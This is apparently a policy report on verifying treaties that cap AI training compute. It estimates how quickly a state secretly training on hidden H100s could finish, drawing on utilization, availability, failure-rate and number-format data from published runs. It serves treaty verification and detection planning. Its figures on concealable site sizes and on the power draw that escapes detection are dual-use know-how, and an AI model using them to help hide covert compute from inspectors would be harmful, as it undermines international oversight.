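# Best-Case or Typical Utilization: How Fast a Cheater Verifiers of an AI Treaty Should Assume

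## What a detection window is and how training time sets it

Several groups have proposed international treaties that would cap the amount of computation anyone may use to train an AI model. The caps are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A verifier, the state or body that checks compliance, would have to discover any party secretly training a forbidden model (a cheater) early enough to stop the training before it finishes. The detection window is the longest that discovery can take, counted from the first day of training, and still leave time to stop the run.

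The end of training matters because a finished model is much harder to control than an unfinished one. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, but Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that whoever holds the finished model can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer graphics cards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which takes more invasive measures.

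The length of the detection window depends on how fast the cheater's chips work, and inspectors cannot measure the speed of chips they haven't found. An analyst might estimate that the same 10,000 hidden chips would take two months or five to train the same forbidden model, depending only on how efficiently the analyst assumes they work. Specialists differ on which figure inspectors should plan for. Shavit's calculations assume that every chip runs at its full rated speed. In the essay *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) draw on nuclear arms control and warn AI verifiers against planning for the worst case.

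### The training-time formula

Training time is the number of calendar days from the start of the forbidden run to its end. It follows from five quantities:

T = C / (N × P × U × A)

- C is the FLOP requirement, the total FLOP the cheater needs to reach its goal.
- N is the number of chips.
- P is the peak throughput of one chip, the FLOP per second (FLOP/s) it could do if it were never idle.
- U is utilization, the useful training FLOP/s divided by peak throughput while training is running.
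- A is availability, the share of calendar time in which training makes progress.

When P is in FLOP per second, T is in seconds, and dividing T by 86,400 converts it to days. Doubling the FLOP requirement doubles the training time, as does halving any of the four quantities in the denominator.

A chip's peak throughput depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each value in training. The Nvidia H100, which most of this literature uses as its unit, does about 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit formats (FP16 and BF16) and about twice that in the 8-bit format, FP8. NVIDIA also advertises a sparsity feature, which exploits regular patterns of zeros in a model and doubles the quoted figures. The product page's 3,958 trillion FLOP/s is the 8-bit figure with sparsity, so Parshall (2026) halves it to get a usable 8-bit rate in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side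 power monitoring*, a study of how electricity records could expose covert training. An analyst who mistook the product-page figure for the 16-bit peak would overstate it by a factor of four.

Treaty drafters have to decide how to count operations in different formats. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the operations in the format used, whichever is higher, so 8-bit operations count in full. Under this rule, training in 8 bits doesn't reduce a cheater's FLOP requirement, but it lets the cheater work up to twice as fast.

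Utilization, often called model FLOP utilization or MFU, falls below 100% because chips wait for data from memory, messages from other chips, and software. It counts only useful arithmetic, which excludes repeated calculations (recomputation). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a language model, counts about six FLOP per active parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) and leaves out recomputation. Utilization also depends on the number format used for the peak. An H100 that delivers 396 trillion useful FLOP/s has a utilization of 40% against its 16-bit peak and 20% against its 8-bit peak.

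Availability accounts for the time when training makes no progress. When a chip fails, the run stops, engineers restart it from the last saved copy, and the chips redo the work they had done since that copy. Some losses could be counted under either availability or utilization. Beam's developers measured 21% utilization in steady running, but the slow warm-up after restarts pulled the average over all executed steps down to 18%. An estimate that used 18% as U and also lowered A to account for the warm-up would count the same loss twice.

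The formula also treats the hidden stock as one machine. If the cheater spreads the chips over many sites, the sites have to exchange results over slower links. *DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on training methods that need little communication, adds communication time to computing time as a separate term. The simple formula works well for a few large sites but badly for many tiny ones. In Parshall's estimates for a run of 10^27 FLOP, a cheater with 128-chip sites needs 174 of them, against 155 if the split caused no slowdown. With 16-chip sites that also stay within the draft treaty's memory limit, the cheater needs 33,838 instead of 1,235.

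Scher and colleagues calculate how long a small cluster would take to reach the training thresholds in their draft treaty. Sixteen H100s at 50% utilization in FP8 would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft begins to require monitoring, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where it prohibits training outright. This calculation is part of their case for leaving clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At 25% utilization, the two years would become four, and the same argument would support a larger exemption.

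Parshall fixes the training time and calculates the number of chips needed. A run of 10^27 FLOP within 740 days, at 40% utilization in FP8, takes about 19,800 H100s. The 740 days come from an estimate of the longest run worth starting. Beyond some length, a cheater would do better to wait for improved hardware and methods, but a treaty that slows both makes long runs worthwhile. The calculation has no term for availability, so it assumes constant uptime. At 90% availability, the run would take about 22,000 chips.

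### From training time to the window

Detecting a run does not stop it. The verifier has to confirm the evidence, the parties have to decide what to do, and somebody has to switch off the chips or force the cheater to. The response time is the number of days from detecting the run to stopping it, and the definition of the window follows:

detection window = training time − response time

The closest published parallel is *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which presents an economic model of two rival powers that agree to pause AI development. If one secretly resumes, the other has to notice and restart its own programme before it loses its lead. Gan's window is the time the cheater needs to catch up minus the time the other power needs to restart. The subtraction is the same here, but the response is to stop the cheater's training run.

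Gan's model also shows how a fixed inspection standard can become too slow. Because computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, catch-up time in his illustrative calibration falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months a year later. A rule requiring detection within a year would suit the first day of the agreement. But if a party began to cheat at month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met the rule and still detected the cheating too late.

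Verification proposals often leave out the response to a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which reviews how eight proposals would find and control chips, lists this omission among its own limits, since its analysis ends when the verifier detects a violation. Shavit's inspection scheme aims by default to catch a training run within a set number of days after it ends. To catch one before it is complete, he notes, the verifier can look for runs at a fraction of the forbidden size and sample chips on a rolling basis.

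The window matters most where the verifier does not know that the chips exist. At a declared data centre, inspectors can attach a power meter. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that within a day such a meter can detect most training disguised as ordinary use of a model. The strongest method of disguise escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, and it needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. When detection takes about a day, it makes little difference whether the run would have taken two months or five. An undeclared site has no such meter, and finding it may take months.

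### Ten thousand hidden chips

Suppose a cheater has hidden 10,000 H100s and needs 5×10^25 FLOP. That is within the range of proposed legal limits, since the strict ceilings Koopmanschap and Barten collect from existing proposals run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

The estimate of the stock's size is also based on their work. They asked at what site size each detection method stops working. If nobody tries to hide it, a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100) is still mostly detectable, because it draws around 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. One satellite-image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. But they conclude that actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. As a rough ceiling,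 they estimate that on the order of a million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced worldwide remain unaccounted for.

That finding reflects a lack of evidence more than a measurement, since Koopmanschap and Barten themselves say that the 10,000 figure for unconcealed sites rests on a single study and that concealment is under-investigated. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that a 5,000-H100 data centre draws about 6 megawatts, which they judge too little to reveal it, so two such sites could hold the whole stock of 10,000. Parshall is more optimistic about detection, because a 20,000-chip site would draw about 32 megawatts with cooling and only some fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to mask it. But that search needs grid data that the verifier can trust, which a government hiding its own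 project would be unlikely to supply. Ten thousand chips is therefore a plausible stock for a state that works at concealment, and it is at the bottom of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten leave open.

At their full 16-bit peak, 10,000 H100s perform 9.89×10^18 FLOP/s, so a training run of 5×10^25 FLOP takes about 5.06 million seconds, or 58.5 days. At 40% utilization and 90% availability, the chips average 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of their peak, and the same run takes 162.5 days. The 40% is in line with Llama 3.1's training on H100s, for which *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) quotes 38–43% utilization.

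The 58.5 days assumes that H100s run at their full 16-bit peak, but a real project might approach that time by training in FP8. An H100's 16-bit peak is half its 8-bit peak, so a cheater who trained in FP8 at 50% utilization, the setting Scher and colleagues use for their own estimate, would also finish in 58.5 days if no time were lost to failures.

| Assumption for 10,000 H100s and 5×10^25 FLOP | Training time | Window if the response takes 30 days |
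|---|---|---|
| Full 16-bit peak (or 50% of the 8-bit peak), no lost time | 58.5 days | 28.5 days |
| 40% of the 8-bit peak, 90% availability | 81.3 days | 51.3 days |
| 40% of the 16-bit peak, 90% availability | 162.5 days | 132.5 days |

The 30-day response time is only an illustration, but any fixed response time widens the relative gap between the assumptions. The longest training time in the table is 2.8 times the shortest, while the longest window is more than 4.6 times the shortest. If the response took 60 days, the slow run would still leave a window of 102.5 days, but the fast run would leave none, because even detection on the first day would come too late.

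The length of the detection window determines how often inspectors need to visit. Suppose they visit every candidate site once a quarter and always recognise any hidden chips they see. If the response takes 30 days, they would stop the slow run every time but the fast run in fewer than a third of cases, because the fast run's window covers only 28.5 of the roughly 91 days between visits.

### Optimistic, pessimistic, conservative

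Terms such as "optimistic" and "worst case" are ambiguous here because the cheater and the verifier want opposite outcomes. The 58.5-day figure assumes that the cheater's engineering goes well, so it is optimistic for the cheater but pessimistic for the verifier.

"Conservative" is the most ambiguous of these terms, because its meaning depends on which error the writer wants to avoid. Shavit wants to avoid missing a violation, so he "conservatively" assumes perfect use of every chip, which makes the cheater as fast as possible. Scher and colleagues call their 50% utilization in FP8 "realistic but optimistic", and Parshall calls constant uptime "generous"; both assumptions also favour the cheater. An engineer planning a lawful training run would instead call a low utilization conservative, to avoid promising a finish date that the chips cannot meet. A verifier who worried about false alarms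 or too many inspections could just as reasonably call the slower cheater the conservative choice.

To avoid this ambiguity, the rest of this report uses the terms "best-case" and "typical". A best-case assumption sets an input to the value most favourable to the cheater, which gives the shortest window. That means more chips, a higher peak, higher utilization and availability, or a lower FLOP requirement. A typical assumption sets the input to what real training runs usually achieve. Each label applies to a single input, so one estimate can mix them. Parshall's chip count, for example, combines best-case availability of 100% with a typical utilization of 40%.

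## Utilization and lost time: peak, best achieved and typical figures

Utilization (U) and availability (A) determine how much of its chips' peak performance a cheater can use. The best large 16-bit runs have sustained close to half of peak while running. Experienced teams usually get about 40%, and teams new to large runs or to their chips often get about 20%. Runs also lose from 3% to more than 20% of calendar time to failures.

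### Why chips fall short of their peak

A chip's peak throughput assumes that every arithmetic unit works on every cycle at the chip's highest clock speed. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study of Nvidia's own clusters, notes that chips keep changing their clock speed to stay within power and temperature limits. Even a single chip that only multiplies large matrices can fall short of its advertised peak. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training with cheaper chips, reports 270 trillion FLOP/s on an Nvidia L40S advertised at 362 trillion.

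Training also includes work that contributes almost no useful FLOP. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) profiled the training of a small model on H100s in *ForgeTrain*. Matrix multiplications took 56% of the computing time and mostly ran at 70–80% of peak. Attention, the step that relates each word to earlier ones, took 17% and ran at around 40–45%. Most of the remaining time went to simple operations that handle one number at a time. These figures imply a utilization of about 50% before counting the time chips spend exchanging data.

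A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split it across many chips, which have to exchange results constantly. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), up to 20 of each chip's processing units handled communication instead of training. Developers also divide a model's layers between groups of chips that work like stations on an assembly line, with some idle while each batch of data enters and leaves. In DeepSeek's run, the chips were idle for this reason for about 2 seconds of every 20-second step.

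Memory is another limit, especially when the training texts are long. Developers can save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, but the recalculation takes up chip time without counting toward utilization. Reflection AI, the developer of Beam, measured utilization of 21% in ordinary pre-training (the main stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text), 13.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with texts of 512,000. Part of that drop occurs because the *Beam Model Technical Report* excludes attention, which takes more computation as texts get longer, from the useful FLOP.

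Many recent models, including Beam and DeepSeek-V3, use a mixture-of-experts design. A router sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks (experts), so each token uses only a small share of the parameters. This reduces the FLOP per token, but it breaks the work into smaller pieces, adds traffic between chips and leaves some experts busier than others. Using the same standard software on H100s, He and colleagues measured utilization of 48.7% for an ordinary (dense) model with 8 billion parameters and 23.5% for a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion.

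A skilled team can remove much of the waste caused by software. Reflection's engineers cut the time per step by 10% by replacing one routine that had been crowding out communication. DeepSeek's engineers overlapped most communication with computation and restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, which offset much of the disadvantage of the H800's slower links. Engineers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, kept tuning the code during two large runs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilization rose to 1.25 times its initial level in a dense run and 1.58 times in a mixture-of-experts run. Tuning cannot remove the limits on power, memory and link speed, but developers can choose a model that suits their hardware.

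### What real runs have achieved

Meta's Llama 3 405B is still one of the best-documented large runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a utilization of 43% on 8,192 H100s, 41% on 16,384 and 38% in a later stage with long texts. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses the published speed of Meta's earlier LLaMA 65B run to calculate a higher utilization, 49.5%, on an older chip, the A100. The developers of a smaller model report an average of 21% and a peak of 31% in *EngGPT2* (2026).

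Nvidia's current generation, Blackwell, includes the B200, GB200, B300 and GB300. Nvidia's engineers tested their training software on DeepSeek-V3's design using 8-bit arithmetic. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that it reached 368 trillion FLOP/s per H100, 1,048 trillion per GB200 and 1,233 trillion per GB300.

| Training run or test | Chips | Length | Format | Utilization against 16-bit peak |
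|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 2,048 A100s | about 21 days | 16-bit | 49% |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 8,192–16,384 H100s | 54 days logged | 16-bit | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | 54 days of running time | largely 8-bit | 35–44%, depending on the FLOP count |
| DeepSeek-V3's design, Nvidia test (2026) | 1,024 H100s | benchmark | 8-bit | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3's design, Nvidia test (2026) | GB300s | benchmark | 8-bit | 49–55%, depending on the peak used |
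| EngGPT2 (2026) | up to 512 A100s | about 23 days | 16-bit | 21% |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | 21.9 days | 16-bit | 21% |

High utilization is much easier to reach on a few chips. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of small models, reports about 51% on four H100s for models of 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters. The smallest model, with 160 million, reached only 12% because it gave the chips too little work at a time.

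The table also shows that a newer chip doesn't guarantee high utilization. Beam's 21% comes to about 470 trillion FLOP/s per GB300, while Nvidia's engineers got 2.6 times as much from the same type of chip. The comparison favors Nvidia because its figure comes from an 8-bit benchmark, while Beam's comes from a 16-bit run that lasted three weeks. Still, it suggests that a team that tuned its training better could have trained Beam considerably faster.

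Published utilization figures may not be representative, because developers choose which runs to write up. Data from Nvidia's internal clusters are less selective. Pedersen and colleagues found that training jobs there averaged about 20% utilization over two weeks, well below the 35–50% they regard as healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported utilization, and the average covers many kinds of job, so it probably understates what a single carefully prepared run would achieve.

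The self-reported figures can also be wrong. The figure for one 288-chip job in those clusters was 54%, apparently one of the best, but the chips' hardware counters showed 26%, because the training software had miscounted the FLOP of an unusual model design. If a verifier collected the highest figures developers report without checking how they counted, some of those figures would be errors.

Reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training, uses chips far less efficiently. The model attempts tasks and learns from a score, so most chips spend their time generating text instead of updating the model. Generating text requires moving a lot of data for each operation, which leaves the arithmetic units underused. Reflection ran reinforcement learning for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GB300s, with 3.9 to 5.4 chips generating text for every chip that trained, so only 16–20% of the chips were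 updating the model. If those chips achieved the 7.7–13.7% utilization that Reflection measured with long texts, the updates used about 1–3% of the whole cluster's 16-bit peak. *EngGPT2* also reports utilization well below 10% for the stages after pre-training. A verifier who applied pre-training utilization to a run made up largely of reinforcement learning would expect the cheater to finish much sooner than it actually would.

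### The number-format trap

A utilization percentage means nothing without the peak it refers to, and DeepSeek-V3 shows how an analyst can go wrong by a factor of two. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the model uses 37 billion parameters per token, and that pre-training took 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million H800-hours. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, the calculation is:

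- Total FLOP: 6 × 3.7×10^10 × 1.48×10^13 = 3.29×10^24
- Chip-seconds: 2.664×10^6 × 3,600 = 9.59×10^9
- Average speed: 3.29×10^24 / 9.59×10^9 = 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip

The H800's slower links do not affect its peak. *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models* (2026) lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit for both the H800 and the H100. DeepSeek's 343 trillion FLOP/s is therefore 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak and 17% of its 8-bit peak.

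The error comes from multiplying a percentage of one peak by the other peak. Suppose an analyst reads that DeepSeek reached 35%, knows that it trained in 8 bits, and multiplies 35% by the 8-bit peak. The result is nearly 690 trillion FLOP/s, twice the real speed. With 10,000 chips and no lost time, a run of 5×10^25 FLOP would take 169 days at DeepSeek's real speed, but the analyst would expect 84. Multiplying 17% by the 16-bit peak gives an estimate that is too long, 338 days.

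The way developers count FLOP also matters, though less. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives two figures for the same training speed, 385 and 432 trillion FLOP/s, which are 39% and 44% of the 16-bit peak. The lower figure counts only the attention calculations that the model needs, while the higher one counts the full attention matrix. The six-FLOP rule omits the attention matrix calculations, so it gives only 343 trillion. An analyst should use the same counting method for the cheater's FLOP requirement and the utilization figure.

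Engineers now commonly report utilization for 8-bit and even 4-bit training as a percentage of the 16-bit peak. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) does this for 8-bit runs on B300s because those runs mix formats, and warns that the percentage is not utilization of the 8-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does the same for 4-bit training. Utilization reported this way could in principle exceed 100%. Sources also differ on the 16-bit peak of a Blackwell chip. The Beam developers use 2,250 trillion FLOP/s for their GB300s, while the 4-bit paper derives 2,500 trillion for the GB200 from Nvidia's specification of a full rack.

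In practice, moving from 16 bits to 8 less than doubles the speed of training. DeepSeek's 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip in 8 bits is slightly below the 400 trillion that Meta got in 16 bits on 16,384 H100s. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design and slower links seem to have cancelled the gain from using 8 bits. A dense model could keep more of that gain. If matrix multiplications take 56% of the time, as in the profile by He and colleagues, halving that time makes training about 1.4 times as fast. Larger dense models spend more of their time on multiplication, and at 75% training would be 1.6 times as fast. A team that gets 50% of the 16-bit peak in 16 bits might therefore get 35–40% of the 8-bit peak in 8 bits, if no other part of the system slowed it down.

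### Failures and lost time

Most large runs synchronize all their chips, so one broken chip can stop thousands. Meta logged 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, 419 of them unexpected. The figures for the other runs in the table below come from Reflection, Wan and colleagues, and a survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), which covers Meta's older OPT-175B. A chip-day is one chip running for one day.

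| Run | Chips | Period | Interruptions | Interruptions per 1,000 chip-days | Time between interruptions with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | 2 weeks | over 40 | over 2.9 | under 50 minutes |
| Beam pre-training | 6,144 GB300s | 20.2 days | 103 | 0.8 | 2.9 hours |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100s | 54 days | 466 | 0.5 | 4.6 hours |
| Beam reinforcement learning | about 10,500 GB300s | about 4 weeks | 99 | 0.3 | 7 hours |
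| ByteDance dense model | 9,600 Hopper chips | about 3 months | 175 | 0.2 | 12 hours |

The developers did not all count the same events. ByteDance's count covers incidents that its system resolved, including deliberate restarts to update the code, while Reflection's count for reinforcement learning covers recorded failures. Many of those failures did not stop the training, because engineers could replace a chip that generated text while the others kept running. Still, the range of failure rates is wide enough to show that the rate depends on the cluster and its operators as well as on the chips.

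How much work a failure destroys depends on how often developers save a copy of the run (a checkpoint). If they save more often, they repeat less work after a failure but spend more time on copying. *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, by the research group Epoch AI, models the share of time lost as c/t + gλt/2, where c is the time each checkpoint takes, t is the time between checkpoints, g is the number of chips and λ is the failure rate per chip. The loss is smallest when t = √(2c/gλ).

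From Meta's log, Epoch AI derives one failure per 50,000 chip-hours and estimates that Llama 3 lost about 2.1% of its time if each checkpoint cost 2.5 seconds. The formula has no term for the restart itself. If each restart takes r hours, it costs a further share gλr. For a cheater with 10,000 H100s, gλ is 0.2 failures per hour, or one every five hours. The best interval between checkpoints is then five minutes, and checkpoints and repeated work together cost 1.7%. The total depends mainly on the restart:

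- With one-minute restarts, the cheater loses 2% of the time.
- With ten-minute restarts, it loses 5%.
- With one-hour restarts, it loses almost 22%.

These results roughly match what developers report. ByteDance restarts within a minute or two after most faults, partly because it keeps spare machines warmed up. Wan and colleagues report productive time of up to 97% in a three-month run. In a test on 16,384 chips, each of their checkpoints stopped training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for standard software. Meta reports more than 90% productive time for Llama 3. Beam's developers achieved 77% over the whole run and 92.3% in the last 3.4 days, after relaunching it with fixes.

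Beam's 77% availability counts as lost time 1.7 days in which Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. A cheater with a dedicated cluster would not have to interrupt training this way, and without those days Beam's availability would have been about 83%. The run still lost an average of about 47 minutes per recovery, although half of the time training resumed in less than ten minutes. Repeated work and a few long outages must explain much of the difference. Reflection reports several power failures that disabled all its chips at once, which a model of independent chip failures does not capture.

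Some older or less polished runs lost far more time. The survey describes one that should have taken about 25 days at its measured utilization but took 57. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a run that used up to 512 B200s between 24 March and 13 May 2026. It consumed 253,000 chip-hours, or 41% of the roughly 614,000 that 512 chips could have supplied in that period. The run may not have had all 512 chips throughout, so the 41% does not measure availability, but it does show how much longer a project can take than its chip-hours suggest.

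An analyst has to check which of these losses a reported utilization already includes. Beam's average of 18% includes the warm-up after restarts, when the chips typically needed 34 minutes to return to 90% of their normal speed, so multiplying it by the 77% availability gives 13.9%. The run's totals give a similar figure of 12.8% of the cluster's 16-bit peak, based on 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days. Using 21% instead of 18% would give 16%, which leaves out the warm-up.

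Other developers treat lost time differently. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026), a paper on training with 12,288 chips, averages utilization over the whole run, including restarts, so an analyst should not subtract restarts again. DeepSeek's figures exclude lost time. Its total of 2.664 million chip-hours is exactly what 14.8 trillion tokens would take at its stated rate of 180,000 per trillion, so the 343 trillion FLOP/s measures utilization alone and the analyst still has to account for failures. The chip-hour totals in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) mix the two methods, excluding discarded runs and retries but including startup and recovery for one stage.

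### What secrecy changes

A hidden stock may consist of older chips, since its owner may have collected them over years and cannot openly buy replacements. Older chips can still be useful, since Epoch AI found that recent chip designs stayed in use for training the largest models for a median of 3.9 years after release. They also don't necessarily have low utilization, as LLaMA 65B reached 49% on A100s. But they have a lower peak (P) and limit the choice of number format. For example, an A100 cannot speed up training by using FP8, because Nvidia added this 8-bit floating-point format only in later chips such as the H100. If a stock mixes chips of different ages and they all work in step, the slow ones hold up the rest.

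Repairs are harder without the manufacturer, and a covert site would have to make them alone. Reflection's cloud provider promptly fixed most of the node failures caused by power faults, and its partners fixed its storage problems. Even without such help, a covert site with competent technicians would probably lose only a modest share of its chips. Meta attributes 58.7% of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions to the GPUs, or about 246 in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, 10,000 chips would suffer about 450 GPU faults in a 162-day run. The cheater would lose 4.5% of its chips by the end if every fault permanently disabled one chip, and nearly 36% if every fault disabled a whole eight-chip server. Both figures are probably too high, because many faults clear after a restart. An analyst who subtracts these losses from the number of chips (N) should not also lower availability for them.

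First runs on a new site also tend to have more problems. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) attributes more faulty chips and more maintenance to training on a brand-new cluster. Wan and colleagues report that diagnostic tools often lag behind new hardware, and that their engineers needed more than eight hours of testing to locate one fault. ByteDance's runs sped up by factors of 1.25 and 1.58 as they progressed. This suggests a team that kept its first version of the code would have run at 80% or 63% of the final speed.

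But a state could avoid much of this penalty. Its engineers could practise with permitted training runs on declared chips, then move the tested software to the hidden site. A large covert project might also recruit people who have already run large clusters. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason to lower a best-case assumption, which should allow for a well-prepared cheater, though it is still a good reason to expect lower typical figures.

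### Training code written by AI

AI agents may now replace some of the expertise that good utilization requires. In an experiment by He and colleagues, an agent received a trusted training program as a reference and had to build a faster one for a particular model and chip, starting from an empty repository. The agent first had to reproduce the reference's results bit for bit. It could then change the calculation to gain speed, as long as the model still learned equally well. No human took part once the agent had started.

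The agents beat the human-written software in all seven combinations of model and chip, with relative gains of 4.7–33.2%. The gains were small for the dense models on H100s. Utilization for the largest of these, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 48.7% to 51.2%. For the mixture-of-experts model, it rose from 23.5% to 27.6%. The relative gains were 15.5% and 33.2% on Huawei's Ascend chips, for which engineers have had less time to refine the software. In a longer test on 16 H100s, an agent overtook the human-written software after about ten hours and took another two to three days to reach its final speed.

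A covert team could use such agents without revealing itself to a foreign AI company. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude models, but one used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 built a working program for Ascend chips that slightly outperformed the reference.

These tests used only 2 to 32 chips, where hardware failures and links between servers matter much less than they do with 10,000, so they do not show that a weak team can now match the best large runs. The human-written software that the agents improved on is also freely available, so a lack of code is unlikely to be the main reason some teams get 20%. Reflection built its own software from the same open-source program and still reached only 21% on thousands of new chips. For now, the evidence supports raising a weak team's expected utilization by perhaps 5–20% of its value, and more on unfamiliar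 chips. It gives no reason to raise the best-case figure much, because the agents' best result of 51% is barely above what Meta's engineers achieved on 2,048 chips in 2023.

### Best-case and typical values

For 16-bit training, a best-case utilization of 50% is defensible. LLaMA 65B came within a percentage point of it on 2,048 chips, and small clusters have slightly exceeded it. For 8-bit training on H100s, 40% of the 8-bit peak is a reasonable best case, which would be 1.6 times as fast as the best 16-bit case. This 40% is an extrapolation for a large dense model, and documented mixture-of-experts runs reached only about half of it. Parshall's assumption of 40% in FP8 is therefore close to the best case rather than typical, and the 50% assumed by Scher and colleagues exceeds the best case.

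The measured runs fall into two groups, so two typical cases are more informative than one average. An experienced team on familiar chips gets about 40% of the 16-bit peak, whether it trains in 16 bits, as Meta did, or in 8 bits, as DeepSeek did. Beam, EngGPT2 and the average in Nvidia's clusters are all close to 20%. For availability, the best case is ByteDance's 97%. Llama 3 supports a typical figure of 90% for an experienced team, and Beam's 77–83% supports about 80% for a team on its first large run.

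| Input | Best case | Typical, experienced team | Typical, new team or unfamiliar chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| U in 16-bit training (against 16-bit peak) | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| U in 8-bit training (against 8-bit peak) | 40% | 20% | no good evidence |
| A | 97% | 90% | 80% |
| Average speed of an H100 over calendar time, in trillion FLOP/s | 480 in 16-bit, 768 in 8-bit | about 356 | 158 |

All these values are for pre-training at one site or a few large ones. Getting utilization right matters more than getting availability right, because from the best case to a new team, utilization falls by a factor of 2.5 in 16-bit training alone, while availability falls by a factor of only 1.2.

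## How much computation the forbidden model needs

With the same number of H100s, the fastest cheater would finish a given run in about a fifth of the time the slowest would need. The size of the run is much less certain than its speed, partly because the FLOP requirement (C) can mean either the legal limit, which negotiators write into the treaty, or the capability target, which is the computation a dangerous model would actually take. Nobody knows the capability target, and it falls as training methods improve.

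### The legal limit and the capability target

Once a treaty fixes the legal limit, only the cheater's throughput is uncertain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP in its draft treaty. Ten thousand H100s would cross it in 1.5 days at the best-case 8-bit speed, 3.3 days with an experienced team and 7.3 days with a new one. A verifier who needs 30 days to respond could not stop any of these runs before it crossed the limit.

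The verifier may still have time to prevent a dangerous model. With the same chips, an experienced team would need 33 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, 325 days to reach 10^26 and almost nine years to reach 10^27. A low legal limit helps during this time because a run found after a week would already be a violation. The detection window therefore has to last until the run reaches the capability target, such as the 5×10^25 FLOP in the example of the 10,000 hidden chips.

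There is no reliable way to estimate how much computation the forbidden model needs. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why scaling laws, the usual forecasting tool, fail here. These laws use the amount of training computation to predict how well a model will guess the next word, but nobody knows how to translate that into, say, the ability to do AI research. They also assume fixed algorithms and data, but developers keep improving both.

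Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates how much computation transformative AI would take. Its method produces an upper bound, so the model scales the results by 5/7 around 10^25 FLOP to give more weight to lower values. If the scaling applies to the exponent's distance from 25, an estimate of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30, which would make a training run on the same hardware a hundred times shorter.

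### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. The usual starting point is a threefold fall per year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with a scaling law that predicts a model's error L from its number of parameters n and the number of tokens d in its training data:

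L = E + a/n^α + b/d^β

E is the error that no amount of training removes, and a, b, α and β are constants. To represent better methods, the researchers assumed that a later model behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it has, by a factor that grows every year. Because training FLOP are proportional to n × d, the growth rates for parameters and data add up to a single rate for computation. The researchers fitted variants of this equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. In these fits, the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold fall per year.

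The estimate covers only pre-training and falsely assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In February 2026 the first author, Anson Ho, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and conceded that correcting this assumption might make the growth rate up to nine times slower. A recalculation with updated data widened the 95% interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold per year.

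Two other figures are close to threefold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of running models that reach a given benchmark score. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about a threefold yearly fall in that cost to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Anthropic head Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold.

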